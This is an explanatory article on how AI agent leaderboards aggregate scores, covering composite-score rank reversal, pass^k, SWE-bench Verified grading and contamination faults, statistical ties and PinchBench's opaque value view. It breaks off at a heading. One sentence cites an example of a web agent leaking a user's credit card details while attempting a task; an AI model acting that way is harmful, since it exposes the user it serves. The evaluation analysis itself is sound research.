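# Agent benchmark leaderboards: whether they reflect real problem solving, and how composite scores can hide inconsistencies

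## How an agent leaderboard turns many runs into one score

An agent benchmark leaderboard is a public table that ranks AI agents by their results on a fixed set of tasks. An agent here is a language model combined with software that lets it use tools in a series of steps. It can read files, run commands, query a database or fill in a web form, and after each step it checks the result and continues until it finishes the task or stops without finishing. The tasks imitate paid work, such as fixing a bug in a software project or changing a customer's flight booking. Developers cite their rankings when they release a product, and buyers use the tables to decide which product to try.

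The simplest leaderboards rank agents by the share of tasks they solve, which leaves out consistency and cost. An agent can solve a task on one run and fail it on the next, because language models do not produce the same output each time, and two agents that solve about the same number of tasks can differ tenfold in cost. Many leaderboards therefore publish several measures, and some use a fixed rule to combine them into one number, called a composite score. The ranking then depends on the rule as well as on the agents, and a reader who sees only the composite score cannot tell whether an agent ranks first because of its performance or because of the rule.

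### From runs to columns

A leaderboard row describes a model and the setup it ran in. According to Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents*, evaluating "an agent" always means evaluating the model together with its harness, or scaffold, which is the prompts, tools and control logic around it. Huang (2026), in *What Does an LLM-Agent Leaderboard Rank Actually Compare?*, adds that a row also reflects the stopping rule, the budget and the grading method. In the public records of τ²-bench, a customer-service benchmark, as of June 2026, Huang found that o4-mini's success rate on the telecom tasks ranged from 42% to 99%, depending on the mode of the run.

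Artificial Analysis' *Coding Agent Index Methodology* describes a current example, version 2.1 of an index that the benchmarking firm published in November 2026. Each agent makes three attempts at each of 322 tasks, for a total of 966 runs. Automatic tests grade the tasks in a computer terminal, and another language model uses a list of criteria to grade answers to questions about a body of code. For changes to real software projects, an attempt scores zero if it fails any essential check and between 70% and 100% otherwise. An attempt at any task scores zero if it crashes, runs out of time or ends in a refusal on safety grounds. Artificial Analysis averages the three attempts at each task, then averages the tasks within each of three benchmarks. The final score is the average of the three benchmarks, weighted equally.

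Even a plain average involves a choice about how much each task counts. The terminal benchmark has 66 tasks and the software-change benchmark has 132, so one terminal task affects the index twice as much as one software-change task. Artificial Analysis reports cost, token usage and time alongside the index but doesn't include them in it.

Grading errors carry into every later step of the scoring, and a grader can pass bad runs or fail good ones. The original *τ-bench* (Yao, Shinn and colleagues, 2024) uses simulated shop and airline customers. It compares the database at the end of a conversation with the one correct final state and checks that the agent's replies contain the required facts. An agent that processes a return without first asking the customer to confirm breaks the shop's policy but still passes, so Yao and colleagues call a pass possibly necessary but not sufficient for a good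 episode. Conversely, Anthropic reports that Claude Opus 4.5 failed a τ²-bench task because it found a loophole in an airline's policy that served the customer better than the expected answer.

Graders that check only the end state also don't measure wasted steps, which is one reason for a separate cost column. In *AutomationBench* (2026), a benchmark of office work across connected business apps, an agent that updates a sales record five times gets the same score as one that updates it once, but costs more to run. Time is the least reliable column. *AutomationBench* prefers cost as a measure of efficiency because providers limit how fast customers may send requests, so a slow run may reflect a busy provider. *Holistic Agent Leaderboard* (Kapoor, Stroebl and colleagues, 2025) gives a similar warning about its own timings, which come from hundreds of machines running in parallel.

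### Four ways to count a success

When an agent attempts each task several times, there is more than one valid way to measure how often it succeeds. Task success is the share of tasks it solves in at least one of the allowed attempts. Attempt success is the share of all attempts that succeed. Pass@k is the chance that at least one of k attempts at a task succeeds, and pass^k, read "pass hat k", is the chance that all k succeed.

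Yao and colleagues introduced pass^k and gave formulas for estimating both chances from a finite number of runs. Suppose an agent makes n attempts at a task and c of them succeed, and write C(n, k) for the number of ways to pick k attempts out of n. Then, for that task,

pass^k = C(c, k) / C(n, k)

pass@k = 1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k)

and the benchmark's figure is the average over tasks. Take a task with four attempts, two of them successful, and k = 2. There are six possible pairs of attempts. One pair consists of two successes, so pass^2 is 1/6; one pair consists of two failures, so pass@2 is 5/6. With k = 1 the two measures coincide and both equal attempt success. When k equals the number of attempts made, pass@k is simply task success, and this is how *Claw-Eval* (2026), another agent benchmark, defines it.

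Anthropic calculates that an agent that succeeds in 75% of attempts has about a 42% chance of succeeding three times in a row (pass^3), assuming the same success rate on every task. An agent that always solves three tasks out of four and never solves the other one also succeeds in 75% of attempts, but its pass^3 is 75%. A leaderboard with one run per task can't distinguish these agents, because task success and attempt success are then the same number. Such leaderboards are common. According to *On Randomness in Agentic Evals* (2026), pass@1 is too often the only published measure and too often based on a single run.

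### Comparing agents across columns

Some agents can be compared without a formula that combines their measures into one score. One agent dominates another if it is at least as good on every measure and better on at least one. The agents that no other agent dominates form the Pareto frontier. Readers who care only about the listed measures can ignore the agents off the frontier, because each is dominated by an agent on it.

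Choosing between two agents on the frontier requires an exchange rate, usually written λ, which is the amount of success worth giving up to reduce cost or time by one unit. The simplest version ranks agents by success minus λ times cost. Huang applied this to four agents with comparable τ²-bench records. The agent built on Claude 3.7 Sonnet ranked first with λ at zero, and the agent built on o4-mini ranked first once λ passed 0.0514 per dollar. The o4-mini agent was therefore the better choice only for someone willing to give up more than 5.14 percentage points of success to save a dollar per conversation. The right λ depends on the priorities of the person choosing, so the records can't determine it.

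Most composite scores are weighted sums of columns rescaled to run from 0 to 1, with no explicit λ. This rescaling, called normalisation, allows measures in different units, such as dollars and minutes, to be added together. The most common method, min-max scaling, gives the best entry on the list 1, the worst 0, and the others proportionate values in between. For cost, where lower is better, the score is (highest cost − own cost) / (highest cost − lowest cost).

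The following formula is of this kind. Its weights are invented for illustration and come from no real leaderboard:

F = 0.4·(task success) + 0.3·(attempt success) + 0.2·(cost score) + 0.1·(time score)

The leaderboard applies min-max scaling to cost and time across the listed agents. It leaves the success columns unchanged because they already run from 0 to 1. Adding the columns together is a design choice, and a geometric or harmonic mean would lower the score more for one bad column.

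### An invented board with two agents, then three

On a hypothetical leaderboard with 10 tasks, each agent attempts every task 4 times. Agent A solves 9 tasks at least once and succeeds in 28 of its 40 attempts, so its task success is 0.90 and its attempt success is 0.70. Its attempts cost $4 and take 20 minutes on average. Agent B has a task success of 0.70 and an attempt success of 0.60, and its attempts average $1 and 10 minutes. Agent A succeeds more often but is slower and more expensive, so neither agent is better on every measure.

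With only A and B on the leaderboard, B wins by 0.76 to 0.57. A third agent, Z, has a task success of 0.20, an attempt success of 0.10, a cost of $40 and a time of 100 minutes. Both A and B dominate Z, which finishes last, but adding it puts A ahead of B by 0.84 to 0.76.

| Part of the score | A, two listed | B, two listed | A, three listed | B, three listed | Z |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.4 × task success | 0.36 | 0.28 | 0.36 | 0.28 | 0.08 |
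| 0.3 × attempt success | 0.21 | 0.18 | 0.21 | 0.18 | 0.03 |
| 0.2 × cost score | 0.00 | 0.20 | 0.18 | 0.20 | 0.00 |
| 0.1 × time score | 0.00 | 0.10 | 0.09 | 0.10 | 0.00 |
| F | 0.57 | 0.76 | 0.84 | 0.76 | 0.11 |

B's first win is odd, because success carries 70% of the weight and A is better on both success columns. It is also odd that A and B then swapped places, since neither did anything in between.

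### Stated and effective weights

The two success columns put A ahead of B by 0.11, while cost and time put B ahead by 0.30, the largest gap those two columns can produce. Cost and time therefore affect this comparison nearly three times as much as the success columns, even though they carry only 30% of the stated weight.

Rescaling causes this. A and B are fairly close on success, which the formula doesn't rescale. On cost and time, min-max scaling gives the better of two agents a 1 and the worse a 0, however small the difference between them. If A had cost $1.03 an attempt instead of $4, its cost score on the two-agent board would still have been 0.

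Statisticians who build indices of countries and universities have long known about this problem. *Ratings and rankings* (Paruolo, Saisana and Saltelli, 2011) states that "nominal weights are not a measure of variable importance". It gives the example of a dean who scores professors on publications, teaching and administration, weighting each one third. If the three measures are unrelated and publications have a variance of 7 against 1 for each of the others, the squared correlation with the final index is 0.78 for publications and under 0.02 for each of the other two, so the ranking mostly reflects publications despite the equal weights.

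One way to put a number on this goes back, as Paruolo and colleagues relate, to work by Stanley and Wang in 1968. The effective weight of a column is the covariance between the weighted column and the final score, divided by the variance of the score. The effective weights add up to 1. With just two agents on the board the calculation reduces to each column's share of the gap between them, and for A and B it gives this:

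| Column | Stated weight | Effective weight, A and B only |
|---|---|---|
| Task success | 0.40 | −0.42 |
| Attempt success | 0.30 | −0.16 |
| Cost | 0.20 | 1.05 |
| Time | 0.10 | 0.53 |

The minus signs mean that the success columns run opposite to the final order. Paruolo and colleagues dislike this measure partly because it can be negative. They prefer the share of the index's variance that would disappear, on average, if one could hold the column fixed, which can't be negative. For a board with two entries, though, the negative sign seems useful because it shows that the winner won despite the columns with most of the stated weight.

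In a weighted sum, the ratio of two weights is the rate at which a gain in one rescaled column makes up for a loss in the other. The OECD's *Handbook on Constructing Composite Indicators* (2008), a manual for people who build country rankings, also distinguishes these trade-offs from importance, and calls weights "essentially value judgements". Equal weights are value judgements too.

*Beyond Accuracy* (Mehta, 2025) proposes CLEAR, a real composite score for agents in business use that has the same structure as the invented one. It adds up cost, latency (time to finish), efficacy (the quality of task completion), compliance with policy, and reliability, each with a default weight of 0.2. Cost and latency go through min-max scaling. Mehta tested six agents on 300 tasks. Their efficacy ranged only from 68.7% to 74.1%, so it can separate two agents' scores by at most 0.011. Because cost is rescaled,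 it separates the cheapest agent from the most expensive by the full 0.2, over eighteen times as much. Applying the formula to Mehta's published columns puts Reflexion, an agent that criticises and revises its own work, last at 0.45, although it has the highest efficacy. A smaller model trained specially for the work comes first at 0.87. A cost-conscious firm may well want that order, but "equal weights" is a poor description of how it was produced.

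The invented formula's two success columns partly count the same thing twice, because an agent cannot solve a task without also adding to its successful attempts. On the board of 40 attempts, the first success on a task raises F by 0.0475, of which 0.04 comes through task success and 0.0075 through attempt success. Every later success on the same task adds only the 0.0075. The OECD handbook warns that two strongly correlated indicators act like a single one carrying both weights. In the dean's case, even after all three measures are given the same variance, a correlation of 0.7 between teaching and administration makes each of them count nearly three times as much as publications. The 0.4 and the 0.3 are therefore not weights on two separate qualities, though the overlap is no reason to drop either measure, since attempt success also carries information about reliability.

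### Why a bad agent can change the winner

Adding Z changed the order because it widened the ranges of cost and time. A costs $3 more than B, which was the full range of costs before Z was added ($1 to $4) but only one thirteenth of the range afterwards ($1 to $40). The time range became nine times as wide. B's combined advantage on cost and time shrank from 0.30 to under 0.03, while A's advantage of 0.11 on success stayed the same, because the success columns do not depend on which other agents are listed.

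The change is easier to see as an exchange rate between task success and cost. On the two-agent board, saving one dollar offsets a loss of about 17 percentage points of task success in F. On the three-agent board, it offsets a loss of only 1.3 points. A scores 20 points higher than B on task success and costs $3 more, which is 6.7 points per dollar and falls between the two rates. The weight on cost stayed at 0.2, but adding an uncompetitive agent changed the exchange rate by a factor of thirteen.

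A less extreme Z would also have put A ahead. If Z still took 100 minutes, it would have needed to cost only a little over $7.

Two agents can swap places even though neither agent's own results have changed, which the literature on ranking by several criteria calls rank reversal. Edalatpanah (2026), in *PEJWAK*, studied a supplier-selection example in which changing the set of options caused a reversal, and likewise traced it to the normalisation step.

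People disagree about whether a reversal is a fault. Cabral, Giarda and colleagues (2025), in *Closing a 17-Year Gap*, describe one camp that regards it as an irregularity no reliable method should show. Another camp replies that a ranking method helps someone reach a decision rather than uncovering an existing true order, so some instability only reflects how loosely ordinal data determine the ranking. That reply is persuasive when the data are rough judgements of better and worse, but much less so when they are dollars and minutes, as they are here. A better defence of min-max scaling would be that a weight of 0.2 is meant to cover the span between the best and worst agents on offer. But then whoever runs the leaderboard should reconsider the weight whenever that span changes, and the formula only recalculates the scores.

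It is harder to say how often this happens in practice. Cabral and colleagues re-ran 27 published rankings, made each of the losing options somewhat worse in turn, and found that the winner stayed the same in 96.3% of cases. This is only partly reassuring, because their procedure keeps each worsened option close to its neighbours, and Z is far from all the others. Similarly, removing Reflexion, the most expensive of Mehta's six agents, leaves the CLEAR order of the other five unchanged, but adding an invented agent that does badly on everything, costs $50 and has a latency of 100 on Mehta's scale drops one of the real agents, ReAct-GPT-o3, from second place to fifth.

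Fixed bounds prevent this reversal. Suppose the rules of the invented board had set the cost range at $0 to $50 and the time range at 0 to 120 minutes from the start. A would then beat B by 0.84 to 0.75. With upper bounds of $5 and 30 minutes, and a score of zero for anything beyond them, B would instead lead by 0.69 to 0.64. Neither result would depend on whether Z is listed. Someone still has to choose the bounds, but the choice is now written down and stays the same when agents are added. *AgentPulse* (2026), a composite that mixes benchmark results with signs of adoption and public sentiment, handles missing data in a similar way. It gives an agent with no published benchmark result a fixed 0.5 for that component instead of the other agents' average, so that the stand-in value does not shift as new agents enter.

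### Two questions about an order

Two questions about a leaderboard are easily confused. The first is whether the ranking follows from the board's own data. This means that the published rule, applied to the published columns, gives the published ranking, and that the ranking holds up under changes that shouldn't matter, such as the addition of Z. Anyone with the columns can check this with arithmetic and standard tests. The second question is whether the ranking reflects performance on real work. Arithmetic on the columns can't settle this, because the answer depends on what the tasks are like and what the grader accepts.

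Mehta's paper makes two claims that contradict the table printed beside them. It places three agents, including ReAct-GPT-o3, on the Pareto frontier, and it describes Reflexion as dominated by an agent called Plan-Execute. But the specially trained agent, Domain-Tuned, is better than ReAct-GPT-o3 in every column, including cost, so ReAct-GPT-o3 is not on the frontier. Reflexion has the highest efficacy of any agent, so no agent dominates it. Both claims are wrong about the board's own data, but whether CLEAR scores indicate usefulness is a separate question that these errors don't settle. The paper also writes pass@k for what Yao and colleagues call pass^k, which can confuse readers who compare the two.

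Mehta does have evidence that the CLEAR score is useful. Fifteen people who manage AI deployment in companies each reviewed results on 40 tasks and rated how ready the agents were for use. Their ratings correlated at 0.83 with the CLEAR score and at 0.41 with efficacy alone, which suggests that the columns beyond efficacy matter to practitioners. This is weaker evidence about real work, because the managers rated test results and nobody tracked the agents after deployment. Reweighting a leaderboard's columns also can't reveal differences that none of them record. Kapoor and colleagues observe that benchmarks for web agents give the same zero to an agent that declines to answer and to one that leaks the user's credit card details while attempting the task.

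## SWE-bench Verified: whether a passed test is a solved problem

SWE-bench Verified is a benchmark of 500 programming tasks from 12 open-source Python projects. Each task is based on an issue from GitHub, where the projects' code is hosted. In the issue, someone reported a bug or requested a change, and the project's developers later dealt with it. An agent receives the text of the issue and the code from before the fix, and must write a patch, which is a set of edits to the code. The patch is then graded with hidden tests. Some tests fail on the old code and should pass once the issue is resolved. Others already pass and should keep passing, which shows that the patch hasn't broken anything they cover. A task counts as solved only if every test passes.

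The score is the share of the 500 tasks that an agent solves. It doesn't include cost, rescaling or weighting, so the problem with the invented board of A, B and Z can't arise here. However, the grading can be wrong, and readers can misinterpret small differences between scores.

OpenAI built SWE-bench Verified to repair an older benchmark, SWE-bench, in which some tasks were impossible. Software engineers reviewed 1,699 of the older tasks, with three engineers on each, and kept 500. OpenAI's *Introducing SWE-bench Verified* (2024) presented the result that August as a more reliable measure of whether models can solve real software issues. The best agents passed 50% by late 2024 and 70% by late 2025, according to *The End of Code Review* (2026). Progress then slowed, with scores rising from 74.9% to 80.9% over six months, and on February 23, 2026, OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer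 measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) announced that the company had stopped reporting scores on the benchmark and advised other developers to stop too. Other developers also stopped reporting them. Dong, Zhan and Hu (2026), in *Agent Benchmarks Stop Ranking Before They Run Out of Tasks*, reviewed the documents that seven labs published with 57 flagship models, and the last document to report a SWE-bench Verified score dates from April 2026.

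### Tests that fail correct patches

The first of OpenAI's two reasons was that the tests often reject working patches. OpenAI audited 138 tasks that its o3 model had not solved consistently over 64 runs. At least six engineers reviewed each task, and OpenAI found serious faults in 59.4% of them.

The most common fault, found in 35.5% of the audited tasks, was a test that requires a specific detail of the original fix. In a task from the project pylint, the tests import a function called `get_annotation`. That name does not appear in the issue, so a patch that solves the problem with a differently named function crashes the tests and fails. In another 18.8%, the tests check for behaviour that the task description leaves out. One task from the mathematics library SymPy describes a single issue, but the developers' original change fixed three, and the tests cover all three.

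OpenAI chose tasks that models tended to fail, so the 59.4% doesn't apply to the whole benchmark. But even if the 362 tasks outside that sample are all sound, 82 of the 500, or 16%, are still flawed. The research group Epoch AI had earlier estimated that 5% to 10% of tasks were flawed, which now looks too low.

Faults like these should hold scores down. But agents pass many of the faulty tasks anyway. GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that OpenAI had judged almost impossible, and the public leaderboard points the same way. Liu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Coding Agents Have Converged*, analysed the results that SWE-bench's maintainers had published as of July 30, 2026, and found only 51 tasks that all of the top ten agents fail. Even if every one of those 51 is among OpenAI's 82 faulty tasks, some agent in the top ten has passed each of the remaining 31. (The two 31s match by coincidence.)

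### Answers from memory

OpenAI's second reason was contamination. The projects and their fixes are public, so models may have seen both in training, and an agent that has seen the fix can pass even an unfair test. For example, GPT-5.2 solved a task from the web framework Django whose tests require a parameter named `edit_only` that the issue doesn't clearly ask for. Its written reasoning included the detail that Django had added such a parameter around version 4.1.

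To see how far this went, OpenAI had GPT-5 question GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash Preview about each task, changing its approach over 15 turns. All three models reproduced original fixes or details of task descriptions. Gemini produced details of a task's description and the exact code change from the task's identifier alone.

It is harder to say how many points models gain from memory. Older fixes have had longer to spread across the web, so Liu and colleagues checked whether the top ten agents do better on them. The correlation between the year of a fix and the success rate was −0.07, too small to distinguish from zero. They admit that age is a poor measure of exposure, and they cite an experiment in which models named the faulty file from the issue text alone in 76% of cases on SWE-bench Verified, against 53% for projects they hadn't seen. None of these tests measures whether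 some models gained more from memory than others, which is what would affect a ranking. The Decoder's news report *OpenAI wants to retire the AI coding benchmark* noted that OpenAI may have had a strategic interest in retiring it, since contamination can inflate rivals' scores.

OpenAI recommended a newer benchmark, SWE-Bench Pro, as the replacement for SWE-bench Verified. Five months later, in July 2026, OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* estimated that about 30% of the 731 public tasks in SWE-Bench Pro were broken too, and retracted the recommendation. Pass rates on the public tasks had risen from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months.

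### Tests that pass wrong patches

Yu, Cao and colleagues (2026), in *SWE-ABS*, looked for the opposite error, wrong patches that pass the tests. They used GPT-5 to write stronger tests in two rounds. The first round added tests for lines of code that a fix affects but the old tests never run. In the second, the model deliberately wrote wrong patches, and whenever one passed, it wrote another test to catch it. Yu and colleagues then ran the stronger tests on 11,041 patches by the top thirty agents, all of which had passed the original tests. Of these, 2,184 (19.8%) failed. The leading agent's score fell from 78.8% to 62.2%.

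Dong and colleagues broke the same data down by agent. Among the top thirty agents, the median agent loses 17.7% of its passes, and losses range from 10.8% to 23.2%.

Yu and colleagues examined 100 of the rejected patches by hand to check whether they were really wrong. In 47 the logic was faulty, and 35 handled the main case but missed others. They also inspected the new tests for all 500 tasks and found 53 tasks where the tests required details of the original fix, the fault OpenAI complained of. They corrected those tests. Excluding the 53 tasks entirely lowers the share of rejected patches to 15.2%.

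The leading example from Yu and colleagues is debatable. A Django issue asks for a change in how the software gives a database password to another program. The original test tries only a text password, and 25 patches that passed it fail when the password is a number. A careful programmer would have converted the number to text, as Django's developers did. But the issue, at least as Yu and colleagues summarise it, doesn't mention numeric passwords, so this could be seen as another unstated requirement. It therefore seems fair to estimate that roughly 15% to 20% of passing patches are wrong, depending on how much an agent should work out for itself.

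### What maintainers would merge

Whether a project's maintainers would accept a patch is a stricter standard than any test. For *Many SWE-bench-passing PRs would not be merged into main* (2026), the research organisation METR had four active maintainers of three of the projects, scikit-learn, Sphinx and pytest, review 296 patches that five models had written for 95 of the tasks. The maintainers were not told whether a person or a model had written each patch.

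METR also mixed in 47 human patches that the projects had merged years before. The maintainers accepted only 68% of those. Their verdicts are evidently noisy as well, so METR divides each model's acceptance rate by 68%: a model with 34% of its patches accepted gets a score of 50%. Even after this correction, the maintainers' scores were on average 24 points below the test scores (35 points without it), and roughly half of the patches that passed the tests would not have been merged.

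Some of the rejected patches didn't fix the issue or broke other code. Others worked but were verbose or ignored the project's conventions, and whether these "solved the problem" depends on whether working code is enough. Rejections of this second kind are one reason the maintainers turned down so many more patches than the stronger tests did. The comparison also puts the agents at a disadvantage, since a human developer usually gets comments and a chance to revise, and the models had one try. METR says it isn't claiming a limit on what the models can do, and it suspects that better prompting would fix many of the complaints about quality.

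The maintainers' standard also seems to change the order of the models. METR estimated how long a task can be, in human working time, before a model's success rate drops to one half. When success meant passing the tests, GPT-5 came second at 39 minutes, behind Claude Sonnet 4.5 at 50. When it meant acceptance by the maintainers, GPT-5 fell to 2 minutes, level with the much older Claude 3.5 Sonnet and below Claude 3.7 Sonnet at 6. METR found GPT-5 substantially weaker than the Claude models on code quality. These estimates are uncertain because the benchmark has few long tasks and the maintainers saw only about 60 passing patches from GPT-5, but noise alone seems unlikely to explain a fall from second place to joint last.

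### Ties at the top

Suppose, for the sake of argument, that the tests were perfect. The top of the leaderboard would still be hard to put in order.

In the records that Liu and colleagues analysed, the two leading agents each solve 396 of the 500 tasks. They solve 378 of the same ones, and each solves 18 that the other doesn't. The top ten agents have 285 solved tasks in common, and none of them solves the 51 mentioned above, so their results differ only on the other 164.

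Because every agent faces the same tasks, the right way to compare two of them is to set aside the tasks where they agree. If the two are equally good, the rest should split between them about as evenly as coin tosses. This is McNemar's test, and it gives a rough minimum for a lead that means something:

lead in tasks > 1.96 × √(number of tasks on which the two agents differ)

Neighbouring entries in the top thirty typically get different results on 61 tasks, so one must solve about 15 more tasks than the other, or 3 percentage points, for the gap to be statistically significant. The median gap is one task. Liu and colleagues tested all 29 neighbouring pairs, and none came close to a significant difference.

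Huang reached a similar result with a different method, using records from June 2026. Huang weighted the 12 projects equally, required a lead of at least 2 points, and compared all 45 pairs of agents in the top ten. For 39 pairs, the data were insufficient to tell which agent was better. For one more, the result depended on how the projects were weighted, and the other 5 had a stable winner. Even those 5 are doubtful, because the 95% intervals were calculated for each pair separately, and a few false leads are likely among 45 pairs. When Huang widened the intervals so that all 45 would hold at once, no pair had a clear winner.

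Equal weighting also put a different agent first, but its lead was small compared with the uncertainty in the scores. TRAE with the model Doubao-Seed-Code scored 78.0%, and one of the two agents that had tied for first place scored 76.8%. The interval around each score runs from about 69% to well over 80%.

Stronger tests may not make the ranking more reliable. Yu and colleagues thought that theirs had significantly reshuffled the leaderboard, with the first-placed agent dropping to fifth. Dong and colleagues are more sceptical. Among the top thirty agents, 18 neighbouring pairs have different scores, and the stronger tests reverse 8 of them. Dong and colleagues then deleted passes at random, regardless of patch quality, in the same share as the stronger tests had removed. This also reversed about 8 pairs, with 95% of the random trials reversing between 4 and 11.

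The order of neighbouring agents is noise because the gaps between them are too small to survive either random deletion of passes or more accurate grading. Neighbours are typically 0.2 to 0.4 points apart, which is one or two tasks. If each of an agent's 385 passes has a 17.7% chance of deletion, the agent loses 68 on average, but the number can easily be seven or eight higher or lower. The same is true of its neighbour, so a lead of one or two tasks has little effect on who comes out ahead. Each pair is close to a coin toss, and 18 pairs would produce about 9 reversals. More accurate grading preserved the published order in 10 of the 18 pairs, whereas it should have preserved most of them if that order showed which agent writes better patches.

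The stronger tests are still useful for coarser judgements. The share of wrong patches differs between agents by more than chance would explain, and when Dong and colleagues corrected for it, the group of agents they couldn't distinguish from the leader shrank from 23 to five. This gives some reason to prefer those five to the other 18, but no reason to prefer the third-ranked agent to the fourth.

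Adding more tasks of the same kind would help very little. Liu and colleagues estimate that it would take about 26,000 tasks to distinguish a typical pair of adjacent systems at the top of the leaderboard. Dropping the tasks that all the leaders solve or all of them fail does not help either. It widens the spread of scores in the top thirty from 8.8 to 18.7 points, which makes the ranking look far more decisive, but it still does not distinguish any adjacent pair, because the dropped tasks contributed nothing to the comparison.

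All these calculations rest on one run per agent and leave out the variation between runs, so the real uncertainty is larger.

### Graders of web tasks

Web agent benchmarks have the same problem with grading. Lù, Kazemnejad and colleagues (2025), in *AgentRewardBench*, collected 1,302 runs by four agents on five web benchmarks and had experts judge whether each run succeeded. They then compared the experts' verdicts with those of the benchmarks' own rules and of 12 language models acting as judges. The models are now old, so the results are dated, but few benchmarks have been checked this thoroughly.

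The rules passed only 55.9% of the runs that the experts counted as successes. One rule, for a question about the national park closest to the largest city in Maine, accepted only the exact words "Acadia National Park", so an agent that answered in a full sentence would fail. The judges were too generous. According to the experts, at least 30% of the runs that each judge passed were failures. One judge passed an agent that had been told to buy a box of cereal but had only put it in the cart.

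Here are the success rates on one of the five benchmarks, WebArena, according to each kind of grader:

| Agent | Experts | GPT-4o as judge | Benchmark's rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 55.1% | 64.1% | 30.8% |
| GPT-4o | 42.3% | 50.0% | 25.6% |
| Qwen2.5-VL | 33.3% | 52.6% | 29.5% |
| Llama 3.3 | 22.4% | 27.6% | 18.4% |

The experts scored GPT-4o nine points above Qwen2.5-VL, but both automatic graders scored Qwen2.5-VL higher. In Huang's re-analysis of the runs, Claude 3.7 Sonnet came first overall under the experts' verdicts, while GPT-4o came first under those of a judge built on the smaller GPT-4o mini. The top two were nearly tied, however. On the benchmarks that all four agents attempted, weighted equally, the experts' verdicts put Claude ahead by only 30.0% to 27.6%, with widely overlapping intervals.

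### What the faults leave standing

The scores can still distinguish agents that are further apart. McNemar's test shows no significant differences between neighbours at the top of SWE-bench Verified, but Liu and colleagues used it to separate 14 of the 23 neighbouring pairs on the full SWE-bench test set, which has 2,294 tasks and 24 agents scoring from 0.2% to 52.6%. On SWE-bench Verified, they could separate the leader from the agent in twentieth place, even after correcting for the number of comparisons. The crowding at the top is also fairly recent. In September 2024 the top ten agents spanned 19.2 points, according to Dong and colleagues, and two years later they spanned 3.6.

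Weak tests also don't explain all the progress between generations of models. If an agent scored 79% and its passing patches were rejected at the worst rate in the top thirty, 23.2%, its score would drop to 61%. An agent from late 2024 that scored 50% would still be well behind, even if all its passing patches were correct. Memorization may account for some of the rise, but only a large effect would cancel it.

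In METR's data, the rate at which maintainers would merge patches grew 9.6 points a year more slowly than the test scores. METR calls this weak evidence, and the difference is no longer significant when only the models that were the best of their time are included. The blog Entropic Thoughts argued that merge rates hadn't grown at all in the later part of the data, because a flat line predicts them better than a rising one. Five models, the newest of which is Claude Sonnet 4.5 from 2025, are weak support for that claim. The blog's author concedes that nobody had measured merge rates as carefully for later models.

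A large gap between two leaderboard entries also doesn't necessarily reflect a difference between their models. Claude 3.5 Sonnet appears with nine different scaffolds and solves between 168 and 317 tasks, a 30-point range that is more than three times the spread of the whole top thirty. Liu and colleagues don't attribute the whole range to the scaffold, because the teams behind those entries also differed in effort and skill. Someone choosing a model to use with their own software should still be wary of relying on this leaderboard.

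### Whether an audit trail would help

In *Stop Over-Trusting AI Coding Leaderboards*, accepted by *Communications of the ACM*, Ganhotra (2026) proposes that every published leaderboard should have an audit trail. The trail would cover how people reviewed the tasks and what they removed, which unstated details the tests require, what the makers did to limit leaks into training data, and how much uncertainty remains. It would also include a second score for any part of the benchmark that is cleaner than the rest.

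An audit trail would have caught the pylint and SymPy faults if someone had looked for them at the right time. Three engineers had reviewed every task in SWE-bench Verified before its release, and the faults still got through. OpenAI found them a year and a half later, partly because models had become good enough for their failures to look suspicious. Contamination also grows after publication. An audit trail that ended at launch would therefore have been falsely reassuring, so audits need to be dated and repeated.

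OpenAI's audit of SWE-bench Verified started from tasks that models failed, so it was better suited to finding tests that are too strict than tests that are too lax. A second score from stronger tests would help fix this, and readers who saw 78.8% and 62.2% side by side would have known roughly how much to discount the higher score. METR's finding is harder to cover because a list of faults in the tests would not show that maintainers dislike the code, so someone has to ask them.

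A second score on cleaner tasks wouldn't break the ties either, because a subset has fewer tasks on which agents can differ. Each agent's result on each task is the most useful thing to publish for breaking them. SWE-bench's maintainers already publish these results, and Liu, Huang and Dong all relied on them. Ganhotra doesn't give OpenAI the same credit. OpenAI published the conclusions of its audits but not its labels for individual tasks, so nobody else can rescore the leaderboard without the faulty tasks.

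The proposal would probably make the most difference for the private benchmarks that companies now quote in their announcements. Ganhotra's example is OpenAI's internal Expert-SWE, on which GPT-5.5 scored 73.1% and GPT-5.4 scored 68.5%. If the two models differ on about the same share of tasks as models ranked next to each other on SWE-bench Verified, a 4.6-point lead would be convincing on 500 tasks but could easily be due to chance on 100. OpenAI disclosed nothing in its announcement about what the benchmark contains.

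## PinchBench: agents ranked on different numbers of tasks

All agents on the SWE-bench Verified leaderboard are tested on the same 500 tasks. The first version of PinchBench had 23, and its leaderboard ranked agents that had attempted all of them alongside agents that had attempted only one.

PinchBench measures how well different language models run OpenClaw, an agent for everyday computer work such as email, scheduling and research. Every entry uses OpenClaw, so the entries differ mainly in the model. Kilo Code, which sells a hosted version of OpenClaw and access to hundreds of models, released the benchmark in early 2026. Kilo's *PinchBench v2* describes it as a side project that became popular, and says Nvidia's CEO, Jensen Huang, showed it in a keynote.

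The tasks are office errands, such as turning a plain-language request into a calendar file with the right date, time and attendees, writing a 500-word blog post, sorting emails by urgency, generating an image, or recalling something from an earlier session. *AcademiClaw* (2026), a harder benchmark for the same agent, rates the domain knowledge required by PinchBench's tasks as low. According to PinchBench, scripts grade some tasks by checking the files and the record of the run, Claude Opus grades others against a rubric, and the rest use both methods. Tasks can earn partial credit, so a score of 94.8% is an average grade, not the share of tasks solved.

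### The value view

The leaderboard has separate views for success, speed, cost and value. The first three each sort by one measure, while the value view combines measures. Kilo's *Best Models for OpenClaw* awards "best value" to the model with the highest score per dollar. *PinchBench · Kilo Code 出品的 OpenClaw Agent Benchmark*, a set of independent notes in Chinese, describes value as a combination of success, speed and cost. Neither gives a formula. The leaderboard's code is public, as PinchBench's project page shows, so a programmer may be able to find the rule there, but readers can't recalculate the value ranking from the leaderboard alone.

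If value is score divided by cost, it favours very cheap agents. In the first section's invented example, agent A has a task success of 0.90 at $4 an attempt, which gives 0.225 per dollar, and agent B has 0.70 at $1, which gives 0.70. An agent that solved 5% of tasks at one cent an attempt would get 5 per dollar, more than either, though hardly anyone would want to use it.

Without the formula, a reader also can't tell whether time counts, whether the score is a model's best or its average, or whether the cost is for one task or a whole run. The last question matters a lot when runs differ in length.

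### Issue 53

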